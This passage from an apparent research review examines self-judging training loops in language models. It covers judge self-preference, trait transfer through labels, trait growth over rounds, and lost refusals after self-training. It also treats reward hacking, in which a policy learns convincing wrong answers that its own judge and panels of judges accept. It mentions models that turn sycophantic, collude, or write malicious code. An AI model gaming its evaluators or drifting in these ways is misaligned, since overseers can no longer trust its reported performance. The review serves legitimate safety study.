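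Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that such judges often simply could not solve the problem. They reran this experiment and three other published ones with a control. Where the judge had given a wrong answer, they replaced it with a wrong answer from a different model and asked the judge to compare that with the same rival answer. If the judge preferred the other model's mistake almost as often, it could not have been favouring itself. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The rest was concentrated in larger models. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own mistakes 20 percentage points more often than other models' mistakes, though this figure comes from only 20 problems.

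This is mostly good news for fair comparisons between models, but it is less reassuring for a self-judging loop, because a judge can do harm without recognising its own writing. A judge that finds a certain wrong argument convincing will keep it whoever wrote it, and the policy, being the same model, will probably write that argument often. The spread × agreement formula doesn't account for the reason behind a judge's preference, and the value moves in the same way whether the judge favours its own writing or mistakes a wrong argument for a right one.

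Larger judges seem safer on average but worse when they are wrong. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often a model chose its own answer than a panel of three strong models chose that answer. The excess was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. This is compatible with the 86% figure, which covers only the cases where the judge erred, because strong models err less often.

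Style explains part of the bias. When the same researchers had another model rewrite both answers in one engaging style, the excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for its 70-billion-parameter version. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own texts over others that were about equally predictable to them, so familiarity with the wording does not explain all of the bias. The bias was larger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

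Swapping in a judge from another company would remove any preference for the policy's own text, but not a taste that all models share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text was 0.019 on a scale where 1 is always, with a p-value of 0.14, so it could easily be chance. The data rule out an extra preference above about 0.04 but not a smaller one. These models were older than those in Ansari and colleagues' study, which may be one reason the results differ.

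### Traits that pass through labels alone

The forecast assumes that the candidates differ in the value and that the judge's picks correlate with those differences. If the answers are unrelated to the value, the spread is zero and the formula predicts no movement, but two 2026 studies found movement in this case.

Both build on subliminal learning. In the original experiments, a model with some trait, such as a love of owls, wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on the lists picked up the trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote the numbers instead. It was a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, and a second copy acted only as judge. For each prompt, the student wrote five continuations of a number sequence. The judge computed how probable each continuation was under an instruction to love, for example, cats, and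 under a neutral instruction. The continuation with the largest difference became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer.

The researchers then trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed, and asked both to pick a favourite animal from five. The table shows how much more the first student favoured the judge's animal than the second did, on the study's own preference scale:

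| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one round | 1.22 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
| Imitation, two rounds | 1.92 | 3.72 | 1.92 |
| DPO, one round | 13.34 | 13.24 | 1.36 |
| DPO, two rounds | 8.24 | 9.58 | 0.18 |

One round of DPO moved the preference for cats and lions more than two rounds of imitation did, even though each label carries only one bit of information. The preference for pandas barely moved under DPO. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the judge's initial liking for the animal matters, but they don't have a full explanation.

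The second round is the most relevant to self-judging loops. The study concludes that repetition can strengthen the transfer, as it did for all three animals under imitation. But under DPO, which most self-judging loops use, the gap shrank for all three. The study has too few training runs to show whether this reversal is reliable.

The judging method also matters. Subtracting the neutral score removes almost everything that would normally affect the judge's score and leaves only the trait. Ordinary judges instead read two answers and name the better one. Magistrali and colleagues tried this with a cat-loving judge, telling it to choose the answer closest to its "inner preferences". The student trained on its labels ranked below the one trained on reversed labels on all 50 questions, the opposite of what they expected. A judge that had acquired its trait through training did better for lions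 and pandas but not for cats. The hidden channel is therefore fragile under the kind of judging that Yuan and colleagues used.

### The same effect with an ordinary reward

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) dropped the subtraction and used GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning. The student makes eight attempts at each prompt, a judge scores them, and training raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and the judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. In the main experiments, the judge was the student's own base model, either instructed to love a certain animal or trained to prefer it.

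Students also change during such training for reasons unrelated to the judge's preference. To account for this, Kim and Choi ran each experiment in pairs that differed only in the judge's favourite animal, and measured how far the two students moved apart. They tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of text and pair of animals, with 8 to 28 paired runs in each. Two combinations failed a check on the validity of the student's text. In 17 of the remaining 46, the judge's preference transferred to the student, at a 5% false discovery rate.

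The effects were tiny. A typical transfer score of 0.035 means the odds of naming one animal over the other differed by about 7% between the paired students. The researchers sampled students' answers in twelve combinations, and the animals named shifted in only two. The evidence for those two shifts weakens after correcting for the number of tests.

The researchers also showed that the trait transferred through the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, which was only a few per cent of the reward's variation. They had both judges score every attempt, then split each score into the part the judges shared and the part on which they differed. When they trained students on the shared part alone, the trait no longer transferred in either combination they tested, even though the students changed about as much as before.

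Their account of how this happens resembles the Price equation. To a first approximation, a training step changes the student's preference *B* by

$$\Delta B \;\approx\; \eta \sum_i A(c_i)\, k(c_i)$$

Here *A* is the judge's score for attempt *c<sub>i</sub>* relative to the rest of its group, η is the learning rate, and *k* is how much more probable the attempt becomes when the model shifts slightly toward the preference. This is again a covariance between what the judge rewards and a property of the answers, but the property is now whether training on an answer would move the preference. Readers can't see this property in the answers, which are lists of syllables and don't show the preference themselves.

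This also explains many of the failures. A judge from the other model family still had a detectable preference in its scores in 45 of 46 combinations, but it favoured different attempts, which did not move the student in the same direction. Transfer reached the researchers' threshold in none of the 46. It also failed in all 16 tests with larger, eight-billion-parameter judges, including judges from the student's own family. Even paraphrasing one sentence of the judge's instruction could remove an effect.

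### From animals to dispositions

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and paired them with judges told to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only syllables or numbers. Transfer appeared at some point in seven of the twelve combinations, each of which had 40 paired runs. By the end of training, students had moved toward the judge's trait in four combinations and away from it in two.

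The largest shift was in the Qwen student that wrote syllables for a judge that favoured harshness. Its description of its own manner moved toward harshness by about 0.95 standard deviations of the difference between paired runs. The effect was consistent but not large in practice. The judge's trait changed the choice implied by the student's answers by at most one percentage point. The evaluations asked the student about its own manner, and models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their behaviour.

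Visible selection is much stronger than the hidden route. In the worked example above, a judge with a weak preference for risk moved the share of gambles by ten percentage points in one round, so an experimenter who trains a model on questions about gambles can mostly ignore the hidden route. The hidden route matters when the training prompts have nothing to do with the value, as when developers train a model on mathematics and hope its caution stays the same. The answers would then barely differ in caution, and the forecast would wrongly predict little change in it.

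In a self-judging loop, the judge also starts as a copy of the policy, which is the condition under which transfer worked best. The judge therefore starts with the policy's hidden preferences, so a frozen judge might pull a drifting policy slightly back toward its starting point, while a moving judge would follow the drift. Neither study tested this, but an experimenter could look for the effect by running the loop on unrelated prompts alongside the random-choice control.

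## When a trait grows over rounds and when it fades

A value can change over rounds even if no judge picks the answers, because each model learns imperfectly from the one before it. To find out what a judge adds, an experimenter needs to know what repeated training does without one. Roe and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of this, from experiments that evaluated more than 1,000 models.

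The researchers planted one of seven traits in a model and trained each later model on its predecessor's output. Four of the traits were moods or manners: superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, and a mystical, effusive style they call bliss. Two were views, cynicism about human nature and pessimism about Nvidia's stock. The last was misalignment, which they instilled with examples of reckless financial advice. When a user asked what to do with a work bonus, a model with this trait recommended putting all of it into one tech startup.

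These loops train without a judge. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for coherence and trait strength, but its scores did not affect training. The experiments are therefore a control for judged loops and can't show what a judge would do. Amplification again means scoring at least 15 points out of 100 above the seed model in the fourth cycle (round) or later.

### Copying the previous model

In the supervised version, Roe and colleagues trained an initial model on a small set of examples that displayed the trait. The resulting seed model answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday decisions, and the next model trained on those answers. Every cycle started again from the initial model as it was before this training, so the trait could pass to the next model only through the text.

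Traits mostly held steady or faded under this procedure, and the exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, superstitious optimism grew strongly, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Using more answers per cycle made the outcome steadier but did not make traits grow. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed at about the same level, and given enough seed examples it could last for at least 20 cycles.

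Two extra examples are unlikely to reverse a real effect, so chance probably decided many of these runs. Roe and colleagues repeated cases in which a trait had grown. When they kept the seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of the 170 repeats, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they retrained the seed model, the trait grew again in only 1 of 170 repeats.

That last figure partly measures whether the seed model acquired the trait at all. Moving from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's hopelessness score from above 5 to above 40, and two more examples raised it above 80. A retrained seed model could easily score low, leaving little hopelessness for later cycles to strengthen.

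The researchers ran a similar test with documents, which is closer to how a model learns from web pages written by earlier models. They gave each model a neutral opening such as "Teenager wins national science competition", let it write the rest, and trained the next model on the results. They tested three traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, a trait that grew with 30 documents per cycle held steady or faded with 50. Some of the 12 may be noise, since a single high score is enough to count as amplification.

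Carrying the weights over between cycles made little difference to these results. It produced no significant growth when a four-billion-parameter model was trained on documents. In supervised training on hopeless answers, it slightly changed which runs amplified the trait but not the overall pattern. Training a model to copy its own text does little to push a trait beyond the level already in that text.

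### Preferring the newest answers

The DPO experiments gave models such a reason. In each cycle, the previous model wrote the preferred answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. This represents users who always prefer the latest version of a product. The label depends only on which model wrote the answer, much like EvoLM's labels, which treat newer answers as better.

When Qwen3-4B carried its weights from cycle to cycle, superstitious optimism and bliss grew reliably, in some runs nearly to the maximum score. Cynicism grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The trait also grew when the researchers took the rejected answers from the model two cycles back. Scores in the early cycles were close to the initial model's, so the growth began from a difference too small for the scorer to detect, and a researcher who stopped during those cycles would have reported a stable trait.

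When every cycle restarted from the initial model, optimism and cynicism scores did not rise significantly above their starting values. The only configuration with any growth combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the odds that a model shows the trait are *e<sup>a</sup>* times the initial model's odds, and call *a* the model's lead. The preferred answers come from a model with lead *a* and the rejected answers from a model with no lead, so training pushes the next model toward the trait in proportion to *a*. If η is the strength of that push, then

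$$a_j = (1+\eta)\,a_{j-1} \;\;\text{(weights carried over)}, \qquad a_j = \eta\,a_{j-1} \;\;\text{(reset)}$$

Suppose the initial model shows the trait 10% of the time, the first lead is 0.2 and η is 0.5. The model then starts at 12%. If it keeps its weights, this rises to 23% after four cycles and 95% after eight. If its weights are reset each cycle, the lead halves each time and the share falls back toward 10%.

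The calculation also suggests that resets may protect a model only while each round changes it a little. If each cycle's training fully minimized the DPO loss, η would reach 1/β. Roe and colleagues used values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, which would put η between 2.5 and 40, and the lead would then grow even with resets. It mostly did not, presumably because they trained lightly, with one pass over 40 to 160 pairs in the main runs. The exception with the larger dataset is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has directly tested how far a round can move the model before resets fail.

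### What growth costs

Amplifying a trait usually damaged the model. In the supervised run where superstitious optimism reached nearly the highest possible score, the answers were mostly emojis associated with luck. Models that grew more hopeless repeated apologies or the same short phrases. These models had lost much of their ability to answer, so someone looking only at the trait scores would wrongly conclude that their personalities had strengthened.

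Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since developers would notice a model that writes only emojis. But under DPO with carried-over weights, coherence scores stayed fairly high while the trait grew, and the visible damage was very short sentences. The researchers also estimated how many plausible next words the model was choosing between, and this number rose with the trait and fell sharply only in the runs that became incoherent. So answers can stay varied while a trait grows, which would leave a judge plenty to select from.

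Sycophancy is a more worrying exception because it grew in some supervised runs without an obvious loss of fluency. These models praised users for stopping their medication or for choosing essential oils over surgery. Their answers became repetitive and full of compliments but were still readable. A developer who relied on coherence to catch unwanted traits would be more likely to miss sycophancy, which users also tend to reward.

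### Why a chain with resets returns to its starting point

Psychologists and linguists studied this kind of process long before language models trained on their own text. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from the previous learner's speech, then speaks to the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up.

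Their learners are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which gives the probability of every possible language before the learner hears any speech, and updates it on what the previous learner says. It then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities and speaks it. Griffiths and Kalish prove that as the chain grows, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability. The first learner's language eventually stops mattering because it enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner.

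The same arithmetic works for a model that can be cautious or reckless. Suppose every learner has a prior of 80% for caution and sees one signal from its predecessor, which matches the predecessor's disposition 80% of the time. A cautious signal raises the probability of caution to 94%. A reckless signal lowers it to 50%. This table gives the chance that a learner is cautious:

| Learners after the first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
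|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain that starts reckless | 0% | 59% | 74% | 79% |
| Chain that starts cautious | 100% | 85% | 81% | 80% |

Both chains approach the initial model's leanings, which may not be what people want. An experimenter who had set a target of 80% might mistake this recovery from both sides for self-correction, but if the prior for caution were 20%, both chains would approach 20% just as steadily. The random-choice control can separate self-correction from a return to the prior, and so can a target that differs clearly from the initial model's leanings.

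More evidence slows the return but does not change where it ends. If the signal were right 99% of the time, each learner would close only about 6% of the remaining distance, and 29% of the original distance would be left after 20 learners. This may partly explain why traits lasted in Roe and colleagues' runs with large samples. A trait that appears to hold for 20 cycles could be fading very slowly.

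Resets matter because the theorem assumes that every learner has the same prior, and restarting each round from the same initial model approximates this. When weights carry over, each model starts with what its predecessor learned, so evidence accumulates across rounds instead of being weighed against the same prior each time. The theorem then doesn't guarantee a return to the prior.

Griffiths and Kalish also require that all learners learn and speak in the same way, and that the chain have no sinks, which are states it can enter but never leave. With several sinks, the end of the chain depends on where it began. Repeated emojis or apologies may be sinks, since a model trained on almost nothing else is unlikely to return to ordinary answers.

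Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a language. This is easy to confuse with the initial model's usual behaviour, but the two can differ. The initial models in Roe and colleagues' work scored below 5 for hopelessness, yet fewer than 20 examples could make them strongly hopeless. Testing only the initial model's usual behaviour would miss traits that it rarely shows but learns easily.

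### From a leaning to a certainty

If learners instead pick the single most probable language, the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information passes between learners, and a disposition that the prior only mildly favors can spread to every later learner. If the signal in the example above were right only 75% of the time, caution would remain the more probable disposition whichever signal arrived. Every learner after the first would then be cautious, although the prior probability of caution was only 80%.

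In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues argue that language models learning from their own examples behave roughly like learners who pick the most probable hypothesis. They prove that, under this assumption, a long enough chain of generations settles on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. Filtering the examples between generations can rule out some hypotheses and so change which peak the chain reaches.

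In one experiment, a model wrote 20 acronyms per generation after seeing the previous generation's examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The starting share of acronyms that spelled common words ranged from 10% to 50%. For four of the five starting shares, more than 90% of the acronyms spelled common words by the end. The chain that started at 10% reached 44%. When the researchers passed only uncommon words to the next generation, the final shares were between 22% and 50%. Common words were evidently easier for the model to produce, though nobody had asked for them.

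Ren and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with repeated DPO while another language model ranked its answers for helpfulness. The answers grew longer during training. When the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high. Too strong an instruction to prefer brevity made the answers much less helpful. The experiment supports their view that filtering steers a chain, but it is weaker evidence about priors. The ranking model may have favored long answers, and the trained model kept its weights between rounds, so it did not start each round from the same prior.

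They acknowledge that a loop in which the model scores its own answers does not directly fit their assumptions, but they expect the broad trends to carry over. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses such chains to infer what models believe, cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Ignoring this difference could let a chain degenerate until models forget their original training data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) comes closer to actual retraining by fine-tuning each generation on 50,000 passages, much more than human participants see in comparable experiments. The larger amount of data should slow the growth of a bias without eliminating it.

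### Safety that fades when training ignores it

The traits that faded in Roe and colleagues' experiments were unwanted, but good habits can fade too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after self-training, and all of them became less safe overall.

Four of the models came from Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and solves them. Running the code in Python checks the solutions, and the model earns a reward for correct ones. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests, and how often the two coding models refused to write malicious software:

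| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Refused malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

HarmBench has only 400 prompts, so a drop of less than about 7 points there could be chance for any one model. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 prompts, and all four models lost between 5.7 and 9.4 points on it, drops that are much less likely to be chance. Shao and colleagues also did their own 200-step training runs of the two seven-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over the run.

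The first two rows need some caution because those models started from versions of Qwen2.5 without the usual assistant training. Such a model sometimes gives a harmless answer because it failed to follow the request. Learning to solve problems could make it better at following instructions, including harmful ones, without removing any safety training. That explanation fits the coding models' refusals less well, since the scorer counted only clear refusals.

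A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already received assistant training also became less safe after training on planning tasks from a self-generated set of environments. SEAgent, a seven-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer, trained on tasks chosen to target its own failures. On 140 risky tasks, the share in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Before training, it refused to insert a horrifying image into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but after training it inserted it.

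None of this training rewarded unsafe behaviour. Shao and colleagues note that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The forecast based on a judge's picks would have missed this decline because it arose during learning, which is the change that the second term of the Price equation measures. Assuming that this term averages zero seems risky for values that never come up in the training data.

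The researchers tried to repair the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with brief safety training. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%, but chance could explain these differences.

### Drift without any training

A model can also drift with fixed weights if the prompt keeps a record of its past rewards. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics problems that they could solve with a coding tool or by unaided reasoning. Using the tool deducted 0.7 points, and reasoning deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On hard problems, the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, but on easy problems it was usually not worth the larger deduction.

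The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool appropriately. They then gave the models easy problems over five rounds and tested them on hard ones. Each model could see its earlier choices and rewards.

| | Tool use on hard problems, start → round 5 | Accuracy on hard problems, start → round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
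| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The two versions with extra training started out more accurate than the plain model and ended up less accurate. The figures vary a lot from round to round, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain, but every model used the tool less at the end. Here the environment did reward the change, because skipping the tool was the better choice on the problems the models kept seeing. The models then also skipped it on problems where that was not the better choice.

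A second experiment shows that rewards also determine whether a trait grows or fades. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough of them colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. When success required four colluders, training against collusion lowered the first-round rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO, but the rate climbed again over three rounds. With the same training but a threshold of six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero.

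Traits did not always fade when models could influence one another. In a bargaining game, Han and colleagues gave some agents the role of raising a number and others the role of lowering it. Qwen3-4B trained with DPO to keep to its role rarely broke it over six rounds, while violations rose in the same model without this training and in GPT-4.1-mini.

### Why the findings differ

Most of the apparent conflict goes away when the experiments are set side by side.

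| Experiment | What the model learns from | What carries over | Does anything favour a change in the value? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | Its predecessor's text, which shows the trait | Mostly text only | No | Usually held or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Newest answers preferred to the initial model's | Weights | Yes, toward the trait | Grew |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO with resets | The same pairs | Text only | Yes, toward the trait | Mostly no growth |
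| Shao and colleagues, Absolute-Zero | Coding problems unrelated to safety | Weights | No | Safety fell |
| Han and colleagues, tool use | A record of rewards | The prompt | Yes, away from the tool | Tool use fell |
| Han and colleagues, difficult collusion | A record of rewards | The prompt | Yes, away from collusion | Collusion fell |

The trait grew only when training pushed it in one direction and the changes accumulated across rounds. Both conditions held in the DPO experiment when weights carried over from one round to the next, but resetting the weights prevented accumulation. Imitation passed the trait on through the text but did not push the model beyond what the text contained, so the trait could persist or gradually disappear.

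Traits faded for more than one reason. In imitation with resets, the initial model's leanings returned at every cycle. In Absolute-Zero, the training text contained no refusals that could have maintained the habit of refusing, and each update built on the last. None of these studies tested Absolute-Zero with periodic resets, which would show how much of the damage comes from accumulation. The comparison is also uneven, because Roe and colleagues ran their DPO experiments on a single four-billion-parameter model and measured traits they had planted, while Shao and colleagues measured safety in models that already had it.

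Yuan and colleagues' loop keeps its weights between rounds and trains with DPO, so small changes can accumulate. Both answers in each DPO pair come from the same model, so the loop doesn't inherently favor the newest version, and the judge's scores determine the direction of change. Values that affect those scores can grow or shrink steadily. Values that the scoring prompt ignores, such as avoiding harm, are in much the same position as safety in Absolute-Zero, and a judge that gives them no weight would not protect them.

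## When the model learns to satisfy its judge

A judge can also fail at the task its prompt sets, which leaves it open to exploitation, usually called reward hacking.

A model can come to satisfy its judge without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model acted as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. Over five rounds, the judge scored each essay and suggested changes, and the author revised it. When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge's scores rose far above those of human raters, whose scores fell in the last revision. A copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time, with no history, gave scores close to the human ones. When author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. Sharing the same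 history therefore seems to have caused most of the inflation. GPT-4 inflated its scores less. Both models are now old, and later experiments added training and an answer key.

### An audit with hidden answers

The clearest measurement comes from Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Answers it accepted became the preferred half of DPO pairs, and answers it rejected became the other half. Zhou then tested the model on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and checked its final answers against a key that never appeared in a prompt or in training. The table gives averages over three runs:

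| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 50.7 | 73.5 |

More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training because the judge already accepted far too many answers. The loop added about 23 points. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still barely changed.

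A rising pass rate could mean that the judge became more lenient, as in the Meta-Rewarding experiment, or that the answers became more convincing. To tell these apart, Zhou froze the original judge and had it score wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 test questions, it accepted 65% of the early wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. The number of wrong answers hardly changed. The later ones that the judge accepted were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. For the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the acceptance rate rose from 44% to 93%, so starting with a stricter judge did not prevent the increase.

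Zhou also ran the loop with the true answers in place of the judge's verdicts, keeping the data and training method the same. The gap moved by less than one point and accuracy rose by three points. With the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. DPO alone therefore didn't cause the inflation. The small gain in accuracy also shows that this setup couldn't teach the model much mathematics even with perfect labels.

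### Where the gap comes from

The gap depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and *m* its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). The judge's pass rate is the correct answers it accepts plus the wrong answers it accepts:

$$\text{pass rate} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy *a* gives the gap:

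$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m$$

In seed 0, one of Zhou's three runs, the judge ended with a false-positive rate of 0.906. Its discrimination, meaning how much more often it accepted correct answers than wrong ones, was 0.059, so it accepted 0.965 of the correct answers and rejected 0.035. With the average final accuracy of 0.202, the gap is 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035, or about 0.716. This is below the three-run average of 0.735 because seed 0 had the mildest inflation. At the start, the false-positive rate was 0.651, and the same calculation gives a gap of 0.507.

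Almost all of the gap comes from the first term. Since *f* can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, so exploitation can widen it most when the model is usually wrong. Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by telling it to return a short structured answer without reasoning first. When Qwen3 models of different sizes could reason, they started with accuracies of 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was only 0.086 to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the model started at 89% and the gap was slightly negative.

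The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the run with a gap of 0.086, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but few answers were wrong. If such a model moved on to harder questions, the gap could widen without any change in the judge.

Low accuracy also occurs without an artificial handicap. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning at length, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems. Zhou left the model unchanged and used its own verdicts to choose one program per problem. Raising the number of candidates from one to 16 widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

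The effect doesn't appear in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise significantly in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five. Someone who had run only one of the two unaffected seeds would have concluded that the loop was safe.

### Predicting which flaw the model finds

A judge may have many flaws, but training exploits only some of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests a way to predict, before training, which flaw a policy will exploit first. For each known flaw, the method multiplies how often the starting policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it. The flaw with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first flaw in only six of them.

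The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs. The predictions were right in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one flaw, and in all six runs with only two flaws present. This resembles the forecast from spread and agreement, in which a judge's preference matters only if the candidate answers differ in the trait it prefers.

The evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on mathematics. Lyu and colleagues planted the flaws in the policy because they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps without doing so. Even with planted flaws, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few answers earn any reward, so each accepted flaw counts for more. The method predicts which flaw the policy exploits first, but in several runs another flaw later replaced it.

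### Why more judges did not help

An obvious remedy is a second opinion from a model that had no part in the training. Zhou gave the answers from seed 0 to judges from other companies and to larger versions of Qwen3:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, start → end | Discrimination, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% → 90.6% | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 0.270 → 0.082 |
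| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| First three together, all must accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 0.311 → 0.086 |

The policy trained only against its own judge, but afterwards every other judge accepted more of its wrong answers. A panel of judges from three model families, which had to approve an answer unanimously, accepted 55% of them, and the average over three runs was 65%. Llama alone accepted 56.8%, so adding the other two judges lowered the rate by less than two percentage points. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%.

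Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which took no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

Zhou offers a proof of why voting fails here. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it is, then so is the panel, under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour can't hurt. The panel will therefore accept a wrong answer that is plausible enough to convince each judge. The proof assumes that the judges respond to a single shared signal, so it doesn't cover a judge that runs the code or looks up the facts.

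Judges also share mistakes when no policy has trained against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ between the errors of *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

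$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The nine judges had a correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Retraining a judge from another random seed adds little independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a second judge trained this way from the same base model added only 0.11 of an effective vote. Choosing more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their errors.

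### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the GSM8K test questions when it worked them out as a judge, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers it saw. Zhou attributes this to anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) explains that psychologists use this term for people's tendency to keep a numerical estimate close to a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one. A judge that starts from a proposed answer may likewise check whether it looks right without working out the correct one.

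Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain left the false-positive rate at 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing answers, and accepted the candidate only if the two matched. The rate fell to 0.012, even though the judge could see the candidate. Both figures come from the 128-question subset, which had only about 90 wrong answers, so 0.012 is roughly one mistake. Hiding the candidate gave about the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

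A judge that works out its own answer without relying on the candidate accepts a wrong candidate only when it has made the same mistake. It therefore can't accept wrong candidates more often than it makes mistakes, which was 7% of the time here. The recomputing judge accepted wrong candidates at a rate of 0.719, ten times this limit, so its verdicts must have depended on the answers it saw. An experimenter can run this test on any judge whose own accuracy is known.

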